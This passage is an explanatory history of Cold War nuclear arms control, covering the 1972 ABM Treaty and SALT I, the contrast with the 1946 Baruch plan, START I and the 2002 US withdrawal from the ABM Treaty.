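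By 1972 the superpowers were much closer to equality, and in May they signed two agreements in Moscow. The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty allowed each side only two defended areas, with 100 interceptors at each. The limits deliberately left both countries vulnerable, in the hope that neither would need more missiles to overcome the other's defences. An interim agreement, part of the SALT I talks, froze the number of long-range missile launchers for five years. The Soviet Union could keep about 1,600 launchers on land to the Americans' 1,054. The Americans accepted the smaller number partly because they had more bombers and were already fitting several warheads to each missile.

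The failure in 1946 and the success in 1972 fit the idea that equals find it easier to agree, but two cases are weak evidence for it. If every negotiation had an even chance of success whatever the balance of power, there would still be a one-in-four chance of this pair of outcomes.

The two cases also differ in other ways. Baruch asked for control of a whole industry, while the 1972 agreements limited a few kinds of large equipment. By then, each side could count the other's missile silos by satellite, so neither had to admit inspectors. Both promised not to interfere with the satellites. Stalin had died, and leaders on both sides had lived through the Cuban missile crisis. Any of these differences might explain the different result. The Non-Proliferation Treaty is a counterexample, because very unequal countries agreed to it.

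The agreements of 1972 did not end the build-up either. They limited launchers but not warheads, and the estimated Soviet stockpile more than doubled between 1970 and 1980. Large cuts came after the START I treaty of 1991, which limited each side to about 6,000 deployed long-range warheads. The two sides' nuclear forces were roughly equal then too, but the Soviet Union was close to collapse and relations were unusually good.

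Equality in weapons did not preserve the limits on missile defence either. In 2002 the United States withdrew from the Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty to build defences against smaller countries such as North Korea. Russia still had a nuclear arsenal of comparable size, but it had far less money and industry and could not persuade the United States to stay.
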